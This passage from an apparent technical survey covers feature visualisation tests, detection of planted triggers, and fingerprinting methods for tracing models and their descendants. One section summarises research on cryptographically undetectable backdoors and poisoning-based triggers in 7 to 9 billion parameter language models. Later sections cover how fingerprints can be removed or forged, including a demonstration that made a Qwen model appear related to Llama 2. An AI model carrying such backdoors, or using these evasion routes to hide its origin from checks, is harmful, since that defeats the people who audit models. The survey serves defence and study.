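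Geirhos and colleagues looked for signs that more linear units are easier to understand. They used 84 GoogLeNet units for which earlier experiments had measured how well people could use the visualisations. For each unit, they started the search from 20 photographs that strongly excited it and measured how much the gradient's direction changed from one step to the next. Less change in the first few steps went with better human scores (a correlation of −0.36). But they found no relationship between the scores and how far the whole search strayed from a straight line (a correlation of 0.02). They call the evidence preliminary, and it doesn't show that making a network more linear would make it easier to understand.

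This approach is of limited use to someone who downloads a finished model, because only the developer can choose its structure.

### Later methods and the layer test

*Feature Accentuation* (2024) introduced a method that does much better on a version of the layer test. It starts the search from a photograph x₀ instead of noise and maximises

s(x) − λ‖a(x) − a(x₀)‖

where s is the activation of the chosen unit and a is the list of activations in an early layer. The penalty keeps the network's early response close to its response to the photograph. Averaged over all layers, the resulting images resembled photographs of the class even more than those photographs resembled one another.

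Part of this success comes from the method itself, which starts from a photograph and penalises departures from it. But the penalty applies to only one layer, so the similarity in other layers is real evidence. If λ is too large, the images score well in early layers but worse in later ones.

People also predicted a unit's response to unusual images slightly better with accentuated images than with photographs. They were right 58.4% of the time with accentuated images, 55.9% with the photographs that most excited the unit and 50.3% with no explanation. *Feature Accentuation* reports a significant advantage, but each average has a standard error of about five percentage points, twice the gap between accentuated images and photographs.

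A visualisation can score highly and still mislead. Accentuating the "school bus" logit in a photograph of an iguana adds school-bus features, and a viewer might conclude that the network had detected them in the original. To prevent this, the method shows changes only where the original photograph already affected the unit. In another example, from Geirhos and colleagues, a unit responds to grass but its visualisation shows realistic cows standing on grass. The picture could pass their test and still suggest that the unit detects cows.

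VITAL should score well too, because it directly matches the activations of real images in several layers. That would also make a high score weak evidence that its pictures are faithful to the network. *Feature Accentuation* acknowledges that keeping a picture close to a photograph may also prevent it from showing irrelevant signals that the network relies on. A planted trigger is an extreme case of such a signal.

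### Triggers that no efficient test can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that, if certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers assume, someone who controls the training can give some models triggers that no efficient test can detect, even with full access to the weights. The full-access proof covers only two simple kinds of model, so it does not imply that the common triggers planted by poisoning are undetectable. Goldwasser and colleagues think poisoning would probably leave detectable traces.

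They also discuss defences that don't require detection. A customer could demand proof that the supplier trained the model as agreed, or add random noise to every input to disrupt the trigger. The noise works only if the customer knows roughly how much the trigger changes an input.

In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) proved that an attacker who works only through the labels of poisoned data cannot make a trigger easy to plant but infeasible to reconstruct. The attacker's training procedure learns from labelled examples which inputs contain the trigger. A defender with as many labelled examples can run the same procedure and learn to recognise the trigger equally well. If the trigger is too hard to learn to recognise, the attacker's training also fails.

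Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using triggers that depended on a secret known only to the attacker. When the secret was simple, the attack and the defender's reconstruction improved together with more examples. Neither did better than chance when the secret was designed to be cryptographically hard to learn.

However, the defender in this proof already has many inputs labelled by whether they contain the trigger. Someone who has just downloaded a model usually has none, and the theorem does not show how to find the first one.

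## Identifying a model and its descendants

Identifying where a model came from requires a fingerprint, not just a test for hidden triggers. Companies that suspect a rival of copying their model can use one, as can publishers of open models who want to check that people follow their licences.

### What a fingerprint has to do

A fingerprint should stay the same when someone measures a model twice, differ between models that people trained independently, and remain recognisable after someone modifies the model. Cao, Jia and Gong (2019), in *IPGuard*, set similar requirements for image classifiers. Let s(f) be the signature of a model f, d the distance between two signatures, and t the largest distance at which the owner still treats two models as related. The requirements are then:

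- d(s(f), s′(f)) ≤ t, where s and s′ are separate measurements of the same model
- d(s(f), s(g)) > t for every model g trained independently of f
- d(s(f), s(f*)) ≤ t for every f* that someone makes by fine-tuning, pruning (removing weights) or compressing f

A single threshold t has to work in every case. If repeated measurements differ by 0.02, fine-tuned copies by up to 0.3 and independent models by at least 0.8, any threshold from 0.3 up to just below 0.8 works. But if a heavily pruned copy differs by 0.85, any threshold that includes it also includes some independent models.

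Signatures also need the same format for every architecture, because otherwise the distance between them can't be calculated. They should also resist attack. *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs*, a survey by Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), distinguishes removal, which hides a real relationship between models, from forgery, which makes unrelated models appear related. Forgery matters because a fingerprint may serve as evidence in a legal dispute.

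People also disagree about what counts as a copy. *Queries, Representation & Detection* (2024) notes that the literature has no unified definition of model stealing. A thief may alter the stolen weights, or train a new network on the original's answers, in which case the copy shares no weights with the original. Cao and colleagues treat two classifiers with the same architecture and training data as different models if they started from different random weights.

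### Why this conflicts with trigger detection

Suppose someone fine-tunes a clean model f on poisoned data to make a trojaned model f†. A fingerprint must place the two models close together because f† is a descendant of f, but a trigger detector must place them far apart. If two clean models have no common ancestor, the fingerprint must place them far apart and the trigger detector must place them close together.

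The conflict appears on a larger scale in the 1,200 vision transformers that Hussein and colleagues used to test TRIGS. All of them descend from a single pre-trained checkpoint, so a lineage fingerprint should classify all 719,400 pairs as related. A trigger detector has to separate the 600 clean models from the 600 trojaned ones, which means telling apart the two models in 360,000 of those pairs.

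One signature can still contain information about both ancestry and trojans. For example, a signature could have two numbers, where the first depends on the ancestor and the second on whether there is a trigger. A clean model might have the signature (0, 0), its trojaned copy (0, 1), and an unrelated clean model (5, 0). The Euclidean distance from the first model is 1 to the trojaned copy and 5 to the unrelated model, so a threshold of 3 identifies the family correctly. A trojan detector would have to use only the second number.

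A detector trained on shadow models learns to do this, so its output contains little information about ancestry. Similarly, a weight-based detector can subtract the ancestor's weights to make a trojan easier to see, but a lineage fingerprint depends on those weights.

TRIGS's images might identify a model if someone compared them differently, but Hussein and colleagues did not test this. They could not have tested it on their transformers, which all belong to one family.

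Some model owners plant their own trigger, called a watermark, and later use the model's response to it to prove ownership. A trigger detector might flag such a model even though the owner meant no harm.

### Images near the decision boundary

Researchers were already using optimised inputs as fingerprints in the late 2010s. IPGuard uses images near a classifier's decision boundary, where two classes have equal logits. It starts from an image that the classifier assigns to class i, chooses another class j, and minimises

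ReLU(Zᵢ(x) − Zⱼ(x) + k) + ReLU(max over t ≠ i, j of Z_t(x) − Zᵢ(x))

where Z is a logit and k sets how far past the boundary the image should go. The expression reaches zero when logit j exceeds logit i by at least k and no other logit exceeds logit i. With k = 0.5 and logits of 3 for i, 1 for j and 2 for the best other class, its value is 2.5. If the search changes the first two logits to 2.4 and 2.9, the value is zero and the search stops.

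The owner makes 100 such images, records the labels that the original classifier gives them, and submits the images to the suspect classifier. The matching rate is the share of images that both classifiers label the same way. A larger k makes the labels more likely to stay the same after the classifier is modified, but also makes independent classifiers more likely to agree with them.

Cao and colleagues tested copies altered by fine-tuning, retraining and pruning, along with independent classifiers:

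| Dataset | Altered copies | Their matching rates | Independent classifiers | Their matching rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 15 | 71–100% | 80 | 0–9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 14 | 99–100% | 80 | 0–2% |
| ImageNet | 10 | 90–100% | 10 | 0–1% |

Fifty of the independent CIFAR-10 classifiers had the same architecture and training data as the original. Like the original, all 50 were at least 91% accurate, so each must have agreed with it on at least 82% of ordinary test images. On the boundary images, they agreed with it at most 9% of the time. IPGuard works because it compares classifiers on images that accurate classifiers tend to label differently.

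An AUC alone is not enough to judge a fingerprint. Another way of choosing images also ranked every altered CIFAR-10 copy above every independent classifier, for an AUC of 1.0. But the lowest rate for a copy was 9% and the highest for an independent classifier was 3%, a gap of 6 percentage points compared with 62 for IPGuard. With such a small gap, a slightly different set of models could have reversed the order.

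Making the 100 images took 38 seconds for CIFAR-10 and about two hours for ImageNet. Verification needs only 100 labels, so it works on any architecture and even on classifiers that are not neural networks. Cao and colleagues did not test copies trained on the original's answers, but suggested that such training might evade the method.

### A single change to many images

Peng, Li and colleagues designed a fingerprint for those copies in *Fingerprinting Deep Neural Networks Globally via Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2022). A universal perturbation is a single small change to pixel values that alters a classifier's answer on almost any image. It resembles the pattern from a trigger search, but it can change the answers for different images to different classes.

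The owner computes a perturbation v from the original model, chooses n varied images, and records the suspect model's probabilities with and without it:

[f(x₁), f(x₁ + v), …, f(xₙ), f(xₙ + v)]

If the suspect model learned from the original's answers, it should have inherited some of the same weaknesses, so v should change its outputs in a similar way. A small network then converts each list into a fingerprint, and the owner compares the fingerprints. Peng and colleagues trained this network using five stolen copies and five independent models, so the method needs a few shadow models.

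On CIFAR-10, the average similarity to the original was at least 0.99 for stolen copies and at most 0.30 for independent models trained on overlapping data. The AUC was 1.00 for clothing images and CIFAR-10, and 0.98 for Tiny ImageNet. In the same comparison, IPGuard's AUCs were 0.83, 0.75 and 0.61. These results are consistent with Cao and colleagues' results, because their altered copies still had most of the original's weights. Boundary images seem to transfer much less well to copies that share only the original's answers.

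Peng and colleagues also modified the stolen clothing classifiers. After fine-tuning, pruning and compression to 8-bit weights, the similarity stayed above 0.88. Extended adversarial training made the copies indistinguishable from independent models but lowered their performance by 17 percentage points.

### Inputs that reveal small changes

A customer who has uploaded a model to a cloud service may want to detect any change to its weights, whereas a durable fingerprint is designed to survive such changes. *VerIDeep* (He and Zhang, 2018) optimises "sensitive samples", inputs for which the model's output changes noticeably after even a slight change to the weights.

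In the earlier two-pixel classifier, 3x₁ − 2x₂, changing the first weight from 3 to 3.1 raises the score by 0.1 for the image (1, 1) and by 0.5 for (5, 1). The score changes more for the second image because the weight multiplies a brighter pixel. In a deep network, finding an input for which the output is sensitive to many weights takes a search.

He and Zhang detected changes to a model more than 99% of the time with fewer than ten queries. Their test could reveal a trojan added after the customer recorded the model's original outputs. It cannot help someone who downloads a model that already contains a trojan and so has no clean outputs to compare with. It also cannot establish ancestry, since a harmless fine-tuned copy should fail the test.

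### A Jacobian made from word substitutions

ZeroPrint, which Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe in *Reading Between the Lines*, is for language models that return only text. It estimates a Jacobian from that text alone. The steps are:

1. Take the opening words of two programming problems and ask the model to complete the code.
2. Make four variants of each request by replacing three words with words of similar meaning.
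3. Send each of the ten requests 20 times, for a total of 200 queries.
4. Use a separate embedding model to convert the requests and replies into lists of 768 numbers, and average the 20 replies to each request.
5. Subtract the numbers for the original request and its average reply from those for each variant. This gives an input difference Δx and an output difference Δy.
6. Find the Jacobian that best relates the two kinds of difference, and average the Jacobians for the two problems.

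The owner does this for both models and calculates the correlation between their Jacobians. In the sixth step, ZeroPrint uses ridge regression, which minimises

Σ ‖Δyⱼ − JΔxⱼ‖² + α‖J‖²

where the sum runs over the four variants and α is 0.001. If each embedding were a single number, the solution would be J = ΣΔxΔy / (ΣΔx² + α). For input differences of 0.1 and −0.2 and output differences of 0.3 and −0.6, this gives 0.15/0.051, or about 2.94. Without the penalty the answer would be exactly 3.

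The penalty affects the estimate much more when each embedding has 768 numbers. The Jacobian then has 589,824 entries, but each problem supplies only four pairs of differences. Infinitely many Jacobians would fit these pairs perfectly, and the penalty selects a small one. The estimate therefore describes how the replies change in at most four directions per problem and gives no information about the others.

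### Do gradients contain more information than outputs?

Shao and colleagues justify the use of gradients with Fisher information, which measures how precisely an unknown parameter can be estimated from an observation. Four times as much Fisher information allows an estimate with half the standard error.

For a single unit, the output is Y = f(WX + K), where W is the unknown weight, f is a non-linear function and the input X is normally distributed with mean zero and variance σ². The value WX + K has variance W²σ², and its Fisher information about W is 2/W². Applying f cannot add information, so the Fisher information about W in Y is at most 2/W².

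The gradient with respect to the input is D = W·f′(WX + K). Near K, it is approximately c₁W + c₂W²X, where c₁ and c₂ are the first and second derivatives of f at K. The variance of this expression alone provides 8/W², and its mean provides some more, so

I_D ≥ (c₁²/(2W²c₂²σ²) + 4) · I_Y

In this approximation, the gradient is at least four times as informative as the output.

However, the calculation assumes an observer who sees the output without knowing the input, whereas an owner who sends chosen queries knows both. If f never takes the same value twice and K is known, the owner can calculate W exactly from a single output of this unit, as (f⁻¹(Y) − K)/X. The theorem also covers only one unit, while a language model combines billions of weights.

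ZeroPrint sends every model the same requests, so the input differences are always the same and the regression is a fixed rule for converting output differences into a Jacobian. The Jacobian therefore cannot contain more information than the eight output differences, which amount to 6,144 numbers. ZeroPrint may still arrange this information usefully, but Shao and colleagues do not report whether comparing the output differences directly would work as well.

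### ZeroPrint's results

Shao and colleagues used LeafBench, a collection of 149 models derived from seven base models. Its 13 kinds of modification include fine-tuning, merging, compression, distillation and different system prompts. The AUC here is the chance that a related pair of models has a higher similarity than an unrelated pair. Every method could use up to 200 queries:

| Method | What it uses from the suspect model | AUC | Related pairs found with 1% false matches |
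|---|---|---|---|
| REEF | Hidden activations | 0.896 | 63% |
| ZeroPrint | Text | 0.720 | 37% |
| TRAP | Text | 0.712 | 23% |
| Model Equality Testing | Text | 0.661 | 33% |
| LLMmap | Text | 0.632 | 25% |
| Sentence Embedding Fingerprinting | Text | 0.581 | 28% |

ZeroPrint beats TRAP in AUC by less than the variation between runs, but its advantage at a low false-match rate is clearer. ZeroPrint would still be hard to use for screening. If 100 of 10,000 models were descendants of the owner's model, it would find about 37 of them and wrongly match 99 others.

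Using 14 variants per problem instead of four, which takes 600 queries, raised the AUC to 0.778. Sending each request once instead of 20 times lowered it to 0.607. Ordinary questions worked less well than code requests, with AUCs between 0.622 and 0.676, perhaps because replies to code requests vary less between a model and its derivatives.

In a small test on commercial models, GPT-4o-mini had a similarity of 0.943 to itself and between 0.529 and 0.578 to three models from other companies. This shows that the fingerprint is repeatable and differs between these models. The test did not include a modified copy of a model, so it does not show whether the fingerprint can recognise one.

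### TensorGuard takes gradients of the weights

TensorGuard also uses gradients, but not the input gradients that this subject is mainly about. Wu, Zhao and Wang (2025), in *Gradient-Based Model Fingerprinting for LLM Similarity Detection and Family Classification*, feed a noisy vector x into a layer with weight table W, which gives the output o = xWᵀ. They then compute how the length of o changes with each weight:

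G = xᵀ · o/‖o‖

Only one of the five kinds of noise they consider involves an input gradient. They calculate statistics such as the mean, standard deviation and norm of G and of similar tables for other layers. They average these over 30 repetitions and add the model's parameter count and number of layers, for a total of 16 features.

The formula limits what some of these features can reveal. Since o/‖o‖ always has length 1, the norm of G equals the length of x, whatever the weights are. If x is (3, 4) and o/‖o‖ is (0.6, 0.8), the entries of G are 1.8, 2.4, 2.4 and 3.2, and their norm is 5. If different weights change o/‖o‖ to (1, 0), the entries become 3, 0, 4 and 0, and the norm is still 5. With similar noise, the norm depends mainly on how many inputs the layer takes.

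A pattern in Wu, Zhao and Wang's results fits this. In Llama 3.2 1B, one type of layer scored about 1.76 under most kinds of noise, while the others scored about 0.88. That type takes 8,192 inputs and the others take 2,048. The square root of that ratio is 2, which is also about the ratio between the scores. They instead attribute the higher scores to the layer acting as an information bottleneck.

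When G has a mean close to zero, its standard deviation also depends mostly on the layer's size. At least ten of the 16 features therefore mainly describe the model's architecture: the four norms, the four standard deviations and the two explicit counts.

The method assigned 47 of 50 derivatives to the correct base model, which gives the reported accuracy of 94%. The full collection has 58 models, but the other eight are the base models themselves, which served as the starting points for the clusters. Without these starting points, the same clustering algorithm correctly assigned only 54% of the derivatives.

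All eight base models differ in size or design, so TensorGuard might have done well just by recognising architectures. A better test would include independently trained models with the same architecture, as Cao and colleagues' set of 50 image classifiers did. All the derivatives also came from one of the eight base models, so the accuracy does not measure how often TensorGuard would wrongly match an unrelated model to one of them. Processing each model took at least an hour and typically used 20 to 30 gigabytes of GPU memory.

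### Fingerprints from weights and activations

An owner who can read a suspect model's weights does not need gradients. According to Shao and colleagues, fingerprints calculated directly from the weights recognise related models almost perfectly. This is plausible because independently trained models have very different weights, while fine-tuning usually changes a model's weights only slightly.

Reordering a model's neurons would make a simple comparison of weight tables fail, so HuRef calculates quantities that reordering doesn't change. Liu and colleagues warn that weight fingerprints are typically weak after distillation or merging. In distillation, a new model learns from the original's outputs and need not inherit any of its weights.

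REEF compares the hidden activations that two models produce for the same texts. It compares which texts each model represents as similar, so it works even when the models' layers differ in width. Liu and colleagues note that methods based on activations or gradients may not reliably distinguish closely related models with similar architectures.

### Fingerprints from likely tokens

In *TokenPrint*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) use a model's most likely next tokens instead. They give each model 250 short texts, such as "The capital of France is", and record the 20 most likely next tokens for each. To compare two models on a text, they divide the number of tokens the two lists share by the number of distinct tokens across both lists. Two lists with ten tokens in common therefore have a similarity of 10/30, or 0.33. The similarity of the two models is the average over all the texts.

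Some tokens are likely after almost any text, so Wu, Zhao and Chen also subtract the overlap between the models' answers to different texts:

| Relationship | Pairs | Similarity | After the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same training data, no shared weights | 3 | 0.48 | 0.35 |
| Fine-tuned model and its base | 3 | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| Same family, different size | 36 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| No documented relationship | 418 | 0.22 | 0.17 |

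Models that shared only their training data were at least as similar to each other as a fine-tuned model was to its base. The top two rows contain only three pairs each, but further comparisons support the result. Models that other organisations had trained on the same public text collection scored 0.35 to 0.43 after the correction, compared with 0.15 for unrelated models. One group of them even had a different type of architecture.

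This could help someone investigate what data a model learned from. But using it as evidence of copying creates a serious risk of false matches, because two companies can legitimately train on the same public text.

Wu, Zhao and Chen also tried to identify the base of each of five models that DeepSeek had made by further training Qwen and Llama models. Out of 33 candidates, the correct base ranked first once and second four times. When they removed the correct base from the list, another model from the same developer ranked first in all five cases. The highest-ranked candidate may therefore be a relative of the correct base.

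### Access, cost and survival

The methods differ in what they need and in how well their survival has been documented:

| Method | Access to the suspect model | Cost per model | Evidence of survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| HuRef | Weights | Can be high for very large models | Withstands reordered neurons |
| REEF | Hidden activations | 200 texts | AUC of 0.896 on LeafBench |
| TensorGuard | Weights | At least an hour | 47 of 50 derivatives assigned correctly |
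| TokenPrint | Ranked tokens, ideally with hidden layers | 250 forward passes | Similarity of 0.92 after 8-bit compression |
| ZeroPrint | Text | 200 queries, under two minutes | AUC of 0.720 on LeafBench |

The last column shows different measures on different models, so it can't be used to rank the methods. TokenPrint is less stable under stronger compression. With 4-bit weights, two models had similarities of 0.82 and 0.85 to their uncompressed versions. The highest similarity between two different models was 0.81, for a base model and its fine-tuned version. Scores this close might make it hard to tell a compressed copy from a fine-tuned one, although both would be descendants.

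TokenPrint can also recognise members of the same family from only the five highest-ranked output tokens, with an AUC of 0.87. It cannot be used when a provider returns only text, without these ranked tokens, but methods such as ZeroPrint can.

### Tests by other researchers

Several fingerprints have performed less well in outside tests, though most of these tests come from teams proposing a rival method. *SELF* (2025) found that REEF can produce severe false positives, depending on the texts used for the comparison. Wu, Zhao and Wang also found that REEF gave similar results for a fine-tuned copy, a relative and an unrelated model. They attribute this to the models' file format, which is an unlikely cause because the format should not change a model's activations once the model has loaded correctly.

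REEF's AUC of 0.896 on LeafBench is compatible with these failures, because a method can rank most pairs correctly and still give some unrelated models a high similarity. When Shao and colleagues allowed only 1% false matches, REEF missed more than a third of the related pairs.

*SELF* also showed that someone who controls the inputs for a version of HuRef can make an unrelated model appear to descend from their own, without changing either model. The demonstration made a Qwen model score as highly similar to Llama 2. A claimant should therefore not be allowed to choose the inputs after seeing the models. Wu, Zhao and Chen took a similar precaution with TokenPrint by fixing its 250 texts before they computed any similarity.

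Fingerprints that rely on optimised prompts may break if a suspect service alters incoming messages, because the prompts are finely tuned. TRAP searches for a prompt that makes the original model give a chosen answer, using the token-swap search that Thompson and colleagues adapted to excite neurons. ProFlingo also optimises prompts, to draw distinctive responses from a model and its derivatives. *EverTracer* (2025) found that deleting even a few characters from ProFlingo's prompts could stop them working.

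ZeroPrint seems less sensitive to such changes. When Shao and colleagues had small language models rewrite its requests, the fingerprints of two models had similarities of about 0.88 to 0.91 to the originals. They did not repeat the test with unrelated models, so the test does not show whether rewriting changed the false-match rate.

*Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025) examined what happens when the company hosting a suspect model tries to defeat identification, and found weaknesses common to families of methods. Surviving ordinary fine-tuning or compression is therefore weak evidence that a fingerprint will withstand a host's attempts to hide the model's origin.
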